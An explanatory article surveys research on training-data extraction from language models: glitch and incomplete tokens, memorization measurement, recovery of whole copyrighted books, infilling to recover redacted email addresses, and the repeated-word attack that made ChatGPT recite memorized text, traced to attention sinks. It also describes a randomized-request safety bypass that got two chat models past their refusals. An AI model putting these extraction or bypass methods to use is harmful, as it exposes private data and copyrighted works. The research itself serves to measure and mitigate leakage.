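Some pairs of tokens are more likely to make a model fail. Computers store many non-English characters as two, three or four bytes, and byte-pair encoding sometimes produces a token that ends partway through a character. Such an incomplete token usually appears next to one of the few tokens that can complete it. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2024) combines incomplete tokens into pairs that are unlikely to occur in training. Models often hallucinated when given these pairs. For Llama 3.1, splitting the same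 phrases into different tokens reduced the hallucination rate by 90%, so the phrases themselves were not the main cause. Land and Bartolo's method would not find these inputs, because it excludes incomplete tokens before testing and does not test pairs.

A model can also fail on an ordinary word when the tokenizer splits it in an unfamiliar way. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules that produced glitch tokens, including "rastructure". The tokenizer had used that fragment to build the token "Infrastructure", so it now split this common word into three pieces, and Qwen3.8 27B no longer handled it correctly. Across the whole vocabulary, Qwen began to fail at least one task on 6.5% of its previously normal tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 9.7%. This is compatible with the finding by Zheng and colleagues that chat models keep most of their performance on odd splits.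 Zheng and colleagues used benchmarks that measured whole tasks, and a model can often infer a damaged word from its context.

A list of bad tokens also misses a common word repeated 500 times.

The largest omission is safety training. An embedding reflects all of a model's training, nearly all of which is pretraining, so a token that is common on the web but absent from the safety data looks normal. Most tokens in a Base64 request also look normal, but there are exceptions. Land and Bartolo traced some of StarCoder2's glitch tokens to a single document full of Base64 strings. An experiment that uses Base64 to study gaps in safety training should check for such tokens first.

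Measuring coverage in safety training would require counting how often each form of input occurs in the safety data. Outsiders can attempt this for fully open models such as Olmo 3, but most developers keep the data private. OpenAI released the weights of its *gpt-oss* models, but the model card describes even the pretraining data in general terms, as a text-only dataset of "trillions of tokens" focused on science, programming and general knowledge.

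### Why perplexity is a poor substitute

Perplexity applies to whole prompts and needs no access to the training data, so it seems to avoid these problems. But it measures how predictable a prompt is, which is not the same as how familiar it is to the model.

A prompt that repeats one word 500 times is very unusual, but measuring its perplexity can make it look more familiar than any normal paragraph. If a model gives the first occurrence a probability of 1 in 50,000, the second 0.1 and each of the other 498 a probability of 0.99, the average loss is about 0.036. The perplexity is then 1.04, close to the minimum of 1.

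Random digits produce the opposite error. If each digit is one token and all ten are equally likely, even a perfect model cannot get the perplexity below 10, however many lists of such numbers it was trained on. A high perplexity here comes from the randomness of the digits and does not measure coverage.

Averaging can also hide a single very unlikely token. In a 200-token passage with a perplexity of 10, replacing a typical token with one the model gives a one-in-a-million probability raises the perplexity only to about 10.6.

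Measurements by Tang and colleagues support this. They placed glitch tokens in natural passages and recorded the loss on the 32 tokens that followed each one. Replacing the glitch tokens with better-trained pieces reduced this loss by 3.8% on average, which would lower a perplexity of 10 to about 9.2. Yet on five of the ten models, 70.7% of sampled glitch tokens caused a failure in at least one of three practical tasks, such as copying a sentence or answering a question about a named product. A glitch token can therefore ruin a model's answer while barely raising its loss on the text that follows. Filters that reject high-perplexity prompts would miss many such cases.

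Counting tokens and short sequences in the training data is the best available way to measure pretraining coverage when that data is public. Embedding-based indicators are a reasonable second choice for single tokens. Neither method measures the coverage of a whole prompt, which still depends on which prompts the researcher treats as having the same form.

### What a vocabulary reveals about training data

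The same methods can reveal something about private training data. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Lennart Finke examined the token embeddings of gpt-oss. The model's vocabulary of 201,088 tokens extends the one used by other recent OpenAI models. The embeddings of about 936 tokens had very small norms, which suggests that these tokens never occurred in training. They included reserved entries and byte values that hardly ever appear in text.

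Some of the non-English tokens with the largest norms were Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. Finke asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 models to translate 50 such tokens and name their language, four times each. GPT-5 correctly identified a Chinese patriotic website all four times but always failed on one of the lottery phrases. A model receives a token only as a number, so it can hardly translate one that was absent from its training data. The correct answers are therefore good evidence that those strings were in the training data.

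The failures also show that the norm is an imperfect indicator. The lottery phrase had one of the larger norms, so it would have counted as well trained in Land and Bartolo's ranking. Finke offers no firm explanation. In gpt-oss, a small norm seems to identify tokens that were never used, but a large one does not guarantee that the model learned what a token means.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* examines tokens at the other extreme, those a model has probably seen often in training. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, clusters of ethically troubling words left a strong pattern in the output layer's weights, which the paper takes as a sign that the words often occurred together in training.

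Membership inference means working out whether a particular item was in the training data. It reveals information about that data, but it differs from extraction. Finke already had every string, because OpenAI publishes the vocabulary, and learned only that the model had probably trained on some of them. Extraction would have produced text Finke did not have, such as the rest of a web page on which a phrase appeared.

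The vocabulary alone reveals even less, only that a string was common in the tokenizer's sample. Some tokens are usernames, so the vocabulary can contain personal information, but a token is at most a short phrase, far below the usual 50-token threshold for memorized text. Someone who finds " davidjl" in the list can guess that a person with that username posted a great deal, but can't tell what the posts contained.

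## Measuring which prompts release memorized text

To find out whether a model has stored a person's posts, and not just a username, researchers have to prompt it and compare its output with the training data. The result depends on the prompt, so these experiments also show which prompts bring out memorized text.

### Extractable and discoverable memorization

Nasr and colleagues use two definitions. Let $X$ be the training set and $\mathrm{Gen}(p)$ the text that a model generates from a prompt $p$. A passage $x$ in $X$ is extractably memorized if someone without access to $X$ can construct a prompt such that

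$$\mathrm{Gen}(p)=x$$

Discoverable memorization also requires the prompt $p$ to be the text that comes before $x$ in a training document, so that $p$ followed by $x$ is itself in $X$.

The first definition describes the threat from an outsider. How much text an outsider can extract depends on their skill and patience, so any measurement is only a lower bound. The second definition requires access to the training data but gives a fixed test. Researchers usually prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and check whether it produces the other 50. Such tests have typically found that models memorize about 1% of their training data.

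A discoverability test prompts a model with text copied word for word from its pretraining data, so these prompts are covered about as well as any input can be. If the model leaked memorized text only on poorly covered inputs, the test would extract none.

### Deciding what counts as a match

Nasr and colleagues use the usual threshold of 50 consecutive tokens. They chose it by measuring how much news articles written after the largest training datasets were created overlapped with older text by chance. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They also excluded strings with very little variety, such as lists of numbers.

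Reading trillions of tokens every time a program looks for a 50-token string would take far too long, so Nasr and colleagues built a suffix array, which lists every suffix of a text (everything from a given position to the end) in alphabetical order. For "banana" the list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Any string that occurs in the text is the beginning of some suffix, so a program can look up "nan" much like a word in a dictionary. It checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the string, and repeats. A list of a trillion suffixes takes about 40 such steps. Suffix arrays need a lot of storage, however. For models whose training data are private, Nasr and colleagues searched nine terabytes of web text instead, and its suffix array took up 45 terabytes.

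A long match can still be misleading if the text was in the prompt. In Cooper's example, a user gives a chatbot the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and asks it to repeat the sentence. The chatbot will do so whether or not it has memorized the book. A good study therefore also tests text the model can't have memorized, to measure how often the method falsely detects memorization.

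### Ordinary prompts are enough for base models

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues prompted nine base models with random five-token fragments of Wikipedia. They generated a billion tokens from each model and searched for matches in its training data. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output belonged to memorized passages, depending on the model.

| Model | Parameters | Share of output memorized | Distinct 50-token strings |
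|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.160% | 365,479 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 billion | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| RedPajama | 3 billion | 0.772% | 1,596,928 |
| RedPajama | 7 billion | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |

The share of output that is memorized is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that repeated the same license thousands of times would score high while revealing almost nothing. The number of distinct memorized strings is more informative, although a single memorized passage of 60 tokens contains 11 overlapping 50-token strings. The count also keeps growing with more sampling. When Nasr and colleagues generated 500 times as much text from the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, they found more than 30 million distinct strings.

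*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* confirmed only about 600 memorized sequences in GPT-2. It used similar prompts, but people had to check the output by searching the web. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods already extracted far more memorized text than anyone could verify.

They also applied both definitions to the same passages, using the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo (the model that also goes by the name GPT-J).

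| | Discoverable | Not discoverable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractable | 1,799 | 618 | 2,417 |
| Not extractable | 3,211 | 11,019 | 14,230 |
| Total | 5,010 | 11,637 | 16,647 |

The true preceding text released 5,010 of the 16,647 passages (30.1%), and unrelated Wikipedia fragments released 2,417 (14.5%). These rates are much higher than for training data in general, so the sample must contain an unusually large share of memorized text. The Wikipedia fragments released 36% of the passages that the true preceding text also released, but only 5% of the rest. This roughly sevenfold difference suggests that leakage depends heavily on how strongly the model has memorized a passage.

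The 618 passages that were extractable but not discoverable show that the prefix test misses some memorized text. Nasr and colleagues suspect this is because the test followed only the model's most probable continuation, whereas random sampling sometimes produces a slightly less probable one.

Five tokens of Wikipedia, a very ordinary input for a base model, were enough to release memorized text. But the experiment didn't include strange prompts for comparison, so it can't show whether they would have released more. The same kind of ordinary prompt drew almost no memorized text from ChatGPT, a chat model, so Nasr and colleagues looked for another method.

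### Rare prompts and rare text

The coverage claim is about rare prompts, but most research on why models memorize is about the stored text. *Beyond Disclosure* lists longer prompts as one factor in memorization, which fits poorly with the claim because the added words are taken directly from the training data. Duplication makes text easier to extract, which is one reason developers remove duplicates.

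Models can also memorize text that appears only once in their training data. Researchers call a string $k$-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and appears in at most $k$ training documents. Memorization at lower $k$ is likely to harm privacy more, because private details usually appear in few places. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on 1,000 passages that each appeared only once in its training data. They gave the model the first half of each passage, generated 20 continuations and kept the most probable one. With the best settings, this continuation exactly matched the real second half for 50.7% of the passages. Prefix tests usually recover about 1% of training data, so this benchmark's passages must be unusually easy to extract, and the figure is a poor estimate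 of how often models memorize text they have seen once. The result still shows that a single exact copy can be enough, unless the data also contained close variants.

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman gave a theoretical reason why a model might retain rare examples. Many kinds of data have a long tail of types that are each rare but together make up a substantial share. Suppose a fifth of all bird photographs show species so uncommon that each appears about once in the training set. One photograph isn't enough to determine whether an odd label is a mistake or the only example of a real species. A program that ignores all such examples will mislabel many new photographs of rare species. The most accurate program therefore has to memorize many one-off examples, including some useless ones.

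Feldman's argument is about memorizing labels, such as the name of the species in a photograph, so it doesn't prove that a language model has to store a phone number exactly. But it explains why training for accuracy may lead a model to retain rare details, and it doesn't depend on the prompt.

*ExpShield* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) suggests more specifically that a model memorizes a text mainly through the tokens that are hardest to predict. These tokens dominate the loss, since a token with a probability of 1% adds 4.6, while one with 50% adds 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model hardest to get these tokens right.

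To test this, they removed the hardest 40% of tokens from some texts before training and then tried to tell those texts from unseen ones. They scored 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.68 when they removed a random 40%. The difference supports the hypothesis, but the experiment measured membership inference, not extraction. Al Sahili and colleagues cite work showing that a text's vulnerability to membership inference doesn't directly predict whether anyone can extract it. The hard tokens also have the most room for their loss to fall, so removing them may weaken the membership test even if it hardly changes what text the model could reproduce. Since these tokens are part of the stored text, the hypothesis is no reason to expect that a prompt full of rare tokens would release anything.

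### Whole books

An average of about 1% can hide works that a model has memorized almost completely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, examined 200 books and 14 models, starting a new 100-token passage every ten characters. For each passage $z$, they calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly the last 50 tokens when given the first 50:

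$$p_z=\prod_{t=51}^{100}\Pr(z_t\mid z_1,\ldots,z_{t-1})$$

For most text, $p_z$ is tiny. Even if the model gave every token a probability of 90%, $p_z$ would be only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorized if $p_z$ is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. The chance of extracting a passage at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p_z)^n$, so a passage at the 0.1% threshold takes about 693 attempts for an even chance of extraction.

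The table shows the share of each of two books that fell in passages above a higher threshold. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its use of books in training.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, $p_z$ at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, $p_z$ at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, $p_z$ at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, $p_z$ at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
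| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the large collection that contained these books. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, the model reproduced almost the entire *Harry Potter* book. Most models had memorized little of most books. Larger models usually memorize more, but at the 50% threshold, Pythia 12B had memorized more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B had.

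Cooper and colleagues also varied the length of the prompt from 25 to 800 tokens. Longer prompts released more passages, but the gains shrank, and some stretches of text were never released. The method passed two checks for false positives. The first used Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. In the one book for which they show results, Phi 4 reproduced only widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible. The second tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained, and only popular quotations and copyright notices reached the threshold.

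These were base models, which readily continue any text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested commercial chat models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with the plain request and produced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly verbatim.

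Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did not comply until Ahmed and colleagues used a safety bypass that tries many randomly altered versions of a request. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book. GPT-4.1 needed about 20 times as many attempts and produced 4.0% before refusing to continue after the first chapter. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk.

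The results for Claude and GPT-4.1 don't clearly support the coverage claim, even though an altered request is an unusual input. Ahmed and colleagues altered only the instruction and left the opening of the book, which indicated what to recite, unchanged. The two models that didn't refuse needed no unusual input. Altering the instruction seems to have mattered only for getting past the refusal, as one would expect if safety training suppresses memorized text or covers odd requests poorly. Nothing in the experiment suggests that rarity in pretraining contributed.

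### Everyday requests

Most chatbot users are not trying to extract memorized text. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chat models from four companies 3,696 ordinary writing tasks, such as a travel post or a tutorial. They searched ten terabytes of web text for matches to the output. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the output belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online.

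Many of these matches are stock phrases, because 50 characters is much shorter than 50 tokens, or about 150 to 200 characters. Only about 2.5% of answers contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000.

People also repeat stock phrases, so Aerni and colleagues compared the models with human writers on similar tasks. At least half of the human texts contained no 50-character match, and the models' texts generally overlapped more. Movie reviews were an exception, because some of the human reviewers had plagiarized. Memorization seems to explain part of the models' overlap. When the researchers asked the models for news articles about real events, the overlap was nearly twice as high for events before the end of a model's training data as for later ones.

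The type of task also mattered. Explanatory writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, although requests for both are common. This is probably because explanatory tasks leave less choice of wording. For example, there are few ways to list the commands for setting up a web server, and many websites already list them.

These models were from 2024, and Aerni and colleagues had to use web text as a stand-in for private training data. Barmina and colleagues did not need a stand-in because they used fully open base models. When they prompted the models with new sentences, even ones that resembled the training data in subject and style, at most 0.03% of outputs were exact copies of training text at least 50 tokens long. With the openings of real training documents, 0.14% to 0.52% were. So resembling the training data is apparently not enough for a prompt to release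 memorized text. A prompt seems to work best when it leads into a particular stored passage, or when it contains so little that the model defaults to the licenses and templates it has seen most often.

### Filling in the middle of a document

The models discussed so far write from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, using the text on both sides. Researchers can therefore test prompts that a left-to-right model can't use directly.

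With ordinary prefixes, diffusion models seem to leak less memorized text than conventional models. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model and a conventional model of the same size on the same data, then fine-tuned both on emails from the energy company Enron. They used 3,000 prompts to try to recover email addresses. Given 10,000 attempts per prompt, the conventional model had at least an even chance of producing the correct address for 213 prompts. The diffusion model had at least that chance for 16 prompts when it filled in one token at a time, and for none when it filled in all the blanks at once.

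The number of steps matters because a model that fills several blanks at once can't use one answer to choose another. If two blanks could be "New York" or "San Diego", it may write "New Diego". Filling them one at a time lets it choose the second word based on the first. Luo and colleagues prove that if the order of filling is fixed and more correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to recover, more steps never reduce the chance of an exact copy.

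In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) argue that tests that prompt a model with only the start of a passage underestimate the risk. They fine-tuned a diffusion model, LLaDA 8B, on known text and gave it 50 tokens of each 100-token passage. It completed 0.18% of passages exactly when given the first 50 tokens, and 0.41% when given the first 25 and the last 25. In the Enron emails, the same change raised the share of email addresses recovered from 1.95% to 6.33%.

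Wang and Asokan's most serious case is a published document with private details blacked out. With everything visible except the address, the fine-tuned model recovered 40.5% of addresses, compared with 1.4% before fine-tuning, so very little of this was guesswork. A conventional model recovered 35.9% from the preceding text alone, and about 50% when they also used the following text to choose among 16 candidates. Both studies measured leakage of emails the researchers had just used for fine-tuning, so the rates do not apply to pretraining data. But in Wang and Asokan's tests, the most effective prompt was again a large part of the original document.

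### Triggers scattered across the embedding space

These experiments test only the prompts researchers thought to try. A systematic search might still find that the inputs that release memorized material cluster in some poorly covered region. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) carried out such a search on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator that converts a written prompt into embeddings and produces a picture from them.

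Researchers chose an image that a model had memorized, then picked 100 random starting points in the embedding space. From each point, they adjusted the embedding in 50 small steps to make the model's output more like the image. All 100 searches produced a close copy. The successful embeddings were slightly farther apart than the starting points, rather than converging on one area. Searches that began from the embeddings of 100 unrelated, ordinary prompts gave a similar result.

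A powerful enough search could make the model draw almost any image, memorized or not, so Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same procedure on training images the model had not memorized. Fifty steps reproduced at most 2% of these images, and reproducing one reliably took more than 500 steps. The short searches therefore mostly found images the model had already stored.

The model's internal activations differed about as much between two triggers for the same image as between the captions of two different memorized images. This is evidence against the idea that the same internal change always precedes the release of memorized material, at least in this model.

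The result is good evidence against a special region, but it comes from an image model, and an optimized embedding may not correspond to any prompt a person could type. The searches also used the target image as a guide. They show that optimization can find a trigger near almost any starting point, but not how often an unoptimized input is a trigger. Unusual inputs could still be triggers more often than ordinary ones.

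## Why repeating one word makes a chat model recite its training text

In 2023, ChatGPT seemed to have memorized almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues gave it five-token fragments of Wikipedia, asked it to copy and continue each one, and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of those tokens were in passages that also appeared in their collection of web text. The rate was higher even for a small open model with 1.3 billion parameters (0.031%), and it was 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model trained to follow instructions but not to converse.

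### What the repeated word released

When researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, it diverged, meaning it stopped following the instruction and began producing unrelated text. Much of this text was nonsense, but roughly 3% of the output was memorized text, about 150 times the rate with ordinary prompts.

Queries costing $200 recovered more than 10,000 different memorized passages. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, puts the number at 27,171. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters. More than 93% of the passages appeared only once, which suggests that many others had not been recovered. A rough extrapolation from GPT-Neo puts the text ChatGPT had memorized at hundreds of millions of 50-token strings, or about a gigabyte.

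The counts are probably too low, because the web collection did not include all of ChatGPT's training data. The researchers also searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found memorized text in 150, whereas the automatic search had found it in 70.

The recovered text included complete poems, computer code, an abstract from *Nature* and a bitcoin address. The researchers checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, and 16.9% contained details that also appeared in the web collection. An automatic classifier gave 133 of the extracted samples a high toxicity score, according to the 2025 version. These samples are not safety bypasses, because nobody had asked for harmful help.

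When prompted with the openings of these passages, ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75%. With near misses included, the figures rise only to about 7.5% and 84%. Since both models had memorized the same text, the text almost certainly came from pretraining.

The gap between the two models fits shared suppression, but the effect of the repeated word fits it less well. If repeating a word only undid ChatGPT's later training, we would expect ChatGPT to leak training text at about the same rate as its sibling model, but its rate was about three times higher. The comparison is imperfect because the sibling was prompted with Wikipedia fragments instead of a repeated word, but it suggests that the repetition did more than undo that training.

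### The reset hypothesis

Nasr and colleagues suspect that a long repetition has the same effect as the end-of-text marker. This marker separates documents that are packed together in training, so a model learns to disregard the text before it. After a long repetition, the model would then disregard both the instruction and the chat format, and write the kind of text that usually starts a web page.

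To look for such an effect they turned to LLaMA 7B, an open base model from Meta, and examined its attention. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and in each attention layer every token has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query $q_i$ of token $i$ with the key $k_j$ of each token up to and including itself, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

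$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the lists. The layer then outputs the weighted average of the values, $\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}v_j$. In LLaMA 7B's last layer, the queries of a repeated token quickly became similar to the query of the marker that begins every input, while the queries of ordinary generated text did not. Tokens with similar queries gather similar information, so the model should make similar predictions after a long repetition and after the marker.

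This evidence is incomplete because the researchers saw the reset-like change in LLaMA 7B, which diverged without emitting training data, and could not look inside ChatGPT, which did emit training data.

The evidence is better for the other half of the hypothesis, that a fresh start releases memorized text. When Barmina and colleagues gave Olmo 3 32B only its document marker, 41.4% of its outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. The openings of real training documents produced such matches in 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs, depending on the model and dataset. A smaller model, Comma, produced them in 10.9% of outputs when given the marker and one common word, which is closer to the state that a repeated word might imitate. Everyday sentences produced matches in less than 1% of outputs from every model.

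Duplicated licenses and code in the training data do not explain all of this. Even when only passages that occurred once in the training data are counted, 6.6% of Comma's outputs from the marker contained a match, compared with 5.1% of its outputs from real openings. The experiment tested only base models, so it shows what a complete reset could release but does not show that repetition causes one.

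### How a model recognizes the first token

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains the divergence in more detail, tracing it to the attention sink, an early token, usually the first, that receives a disproportionate share of the model's attention. Attention weights must add up to 1, even when nothing in the earlier text is useful for processing the current token. The sink absorbs the surplus attention while contributing little information, and it seems to help models write fluently.

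Models learn this behavior from data. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that models trained on little enough data had no sinks. When the first two tokens of every training sequence were random, the sink moved to the second token. When a particular token always appeared in second or third place, that token became the sink. Regularities in the training data therefore partly determine what a model treats as the start of a text.

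Yona and colleagues worked out how the sink forms in LLaMA 2 7B. The process has two stages, and the first depends on causal masking, which prevents a token from attending to later ones. In the first attention layer, a token's query matches its own key poorly, so it mostly attends to other tokens. The first token has no others to attend to, so all its attention goes to itself, and the layer's output for it consists entirely of its own value. This difference allows a single neuron to separate first tokens from later ones perfectly.

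In the next layer, two other neurons respond to the mark by adding very large numbers to the token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents it as it passes through the layers. Later layers then attend heavily to this outsized hidden state, which makes the token a sink.

The first layer has no direct signal for position, so it relies on detecting that there are no other tokens to attend to. This is a weakness because a text that repeats one token a thousand times meets that condition almost as well as a text that contains only one token.

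### Why a thousand copies look like one

Suppose a prompt has $k$ tokens of instructions followed by $n$ copies of a token $x$. Put informally, Yona and colleagues proved that as $n$ grows, the model's representation of the last copy converges to its representation of a text consisting of $x$ alone.

The argument for one layer is short. Let $v$ be the value of the repeated token and $v_1,\ldots,v_k$ those of the instructions. The copies all have the same value, so however the layer divides its attention among them, their contribution is just $v$ multiplied by their total weight. If $\alpha_j$ is the weight on instruction token $j$, the result differs from that of a single $x$ by

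$$\Big\|\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j(v_j-v)\Big\|\le\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector and $\delta$ is a constant that limits how strongly the layer can favor one token over another. The bound halves whenever the number of copies doubles. For example, if the instructions have ten tokens and the layer weights all tokens equally, the instructions receive half the attention after 10 copies, about 9% after 100 and 1% after 990.

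The model can't use position to count the copies, because these models encode position only in the queries and keys. Those determine the attention weights, and an average of identical values is the same whatever the weights are.

The proof extends the result to a whole model by showing that a small change in a layer's input causes only a proportionally small change in its output, so the difference also shrinks to zero in every later layer. In the limit, the model's output is the same as it would be without the instruction or the repetition.

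This refines the reset hypothesis slightly. As the word repeats, the model's state approaches the one it would have after reading that word at the start of a document, which differs slightly from its state at the start of an empty document. That may be why ChatGPT recited novels and poems after repeating "book" or "poem".

### Evidence from inside the models

Yona and colleagues report how many repetitions it takes to create false sinks in four models, which a theorem about infinitely many copies doesn't establish.

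| Model | Repetitions | Layer where the sink forms, counting from 0 | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | 450 | 2 | 1 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 1 | 2 |

To test whether these neurons caused the outsized hidden states, the researchers set the neurons' output to zero (ablation) and gave the models 1,200 repetitions of various tokens. The hidden states shrank significantly for both the marker at the start and the repeated tokens, so the same neurons help create the normal sink and the false ones.

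The ablation is good evidence about hidden states, but the account is incomplete. The theorem applies to every token, yet three of the six tested on LLaMA 2 ("Another", "bit" and "dust") did not produce sinks at any number of repetitions tested. The details of the first layer's behavior were also specific to LLaMA 2. The other models also had sink neurons, but they may identify the first token differently.

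### Whether rarity explains the divergence

Hardly any document repeats one word hundreds of times in a row, so an input that does seems poorly covered by the training data. Repeating a word of two or three tokens is about as strange as repeating a one-token word, so comparing the two tests whether poor coverage explains the recitation. Nasr and colleagues found that after about 250 copies of a one-token word, the probability that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct would write it again fell from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, the probability stayed above 99% even after several thousand copies.

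ChatGPT behaved in much the same way. When asked to repeat a longer word, it either continued indefinitely or replied that doing so would not be productive, and it never diverged into other text. Repeating a longer word would seem as odd to a person as repeating a shorter one, and neither can be common in training data. This large difference is strong evidence against the simple version of the coverage claim, that equally rare inputs should fail at similar rates.

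The attention mechanism offers a better explanation. When a two-token word is repeated, each token can still attend to the other. The attention average therefore never reduces to a single repeated value, so the first layer should not mark the tokens as the start of a text. Yona and colleagues do not test this, but it follows from their account.

The rarity of the word itself doesn't explain the recitation either. Among one-token words, repeating the most effective one made the model recite over 164 times as much memorized text as repeating the least effective, and both were everyday English words. Some words made the model diverge less often, and some led to less recitation once it had diverged.

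Training a model on more long repetitions may well help it handle them. This could delay the failure, and might make it harmless at practical lengths, without removing its cause, because the theorem holds for any model with causal masking and position codes of this kind, whatever its training data. Llama 3 8B needed almost nine times as many repetitions as LLaMA 1 7B before false sinks formed, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute this to coverage.

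### From divergence to memorized text

Models can diverge without leaking training text. Nasr and colleagues later tested 12 open models with repeated words, and all of them diverged, though at very different rates. OPT 1.3B diverged 32.3% of the time and Pythia 1.4B 85.3%. The text that followed was almost never memorized. Both Pythia models tested diverged into training text in less than 0.05% of cases, and LLaMA 65B did in less than 0.14%.

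These models had plenty of memorized text to release, since it made up 0.45% to 0.79% of their output when they were prompted with Wikipedia fragments. The measurement for the repeated-word prompt uses different units, so the exact ratio between the two means little. Still, the results show no sign that repeating a word released more memorized text than the Wikipedia fragments did, and in these base models it probably released less.

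Nasr and colleagues speculate that ChatGPT leaked so much because OpenAI had trained it on the same data several times. They found that models trained for more passes over a dataset leak a larger fraction of it. But more memorization can't be the whole explanation. When prompted with Wikipedia fragments, LLaMA 65B and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct produced memorized text at similar rates, 0.79% and 0.85%. Yet repeating one word hardly worked on LLaMA 65B and worked very well on ChatGPT, which is closely related to the instruct model.

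Yona and colleagues say they do not know how attention sinks lead to leakage. Their main example comes from Pythia 12B, which responded to 50 copies of a short word with an explanation of 3D printing. The explanation resembles a website in Pythia's training data but rewords it, so it would not count as memorized under the usual 50-token test. The passage could also be an ordinary explanation of a familiar subject.

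One possible reason that some models diverge without reciting training text is that a repeated word imperfectly imitates the start of a new document. A normal document has one attention sink, at the beginning, whereas a long repetition can create hundreds. This may lead some models to produce a usable new document and others to produce gibberish. Llama 2 70B became more uncertain before it recited, as expected of a model starting a new document, but the rise in uncertainty was not enough by itself to cause recitation. Nobody appears to have compared the internal states of diverging models that leak training text with the internal states of those that don't.

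### A patch for the sink neurons

Only a few neurons create the false sinks, so Yona and colleagues could try to correct those neurons directly. Their patch reads the sink neuron's output at the second token of the input, which is not a sink in ordinary text, and uses that value for every later token in the prompt and the model's answer. The first token remains a sink, but no later token can become one through that neuron.

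They tested for side effects on five standard benchmarks covering exam questions, common sense, truthfulness, pronouns and school science. The scores changed by the following percentage points:

| Benchmark | LLaMA 1 7B | LLaMA 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
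| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

The researchers call these changes negligible. That is reasonable for the two LLaMA models, apart from the drop on TruthfulQA, but Mistral lost a little on every benchmark, so the patch may have made it slightly worse. The evidence that the patch works is weaker. It consists mainly of example outputs, and the researchers report no rates of divergence or leakage before and after the patch. They also acknowledge that the patch does not fix the underlying weakness of causal masking.

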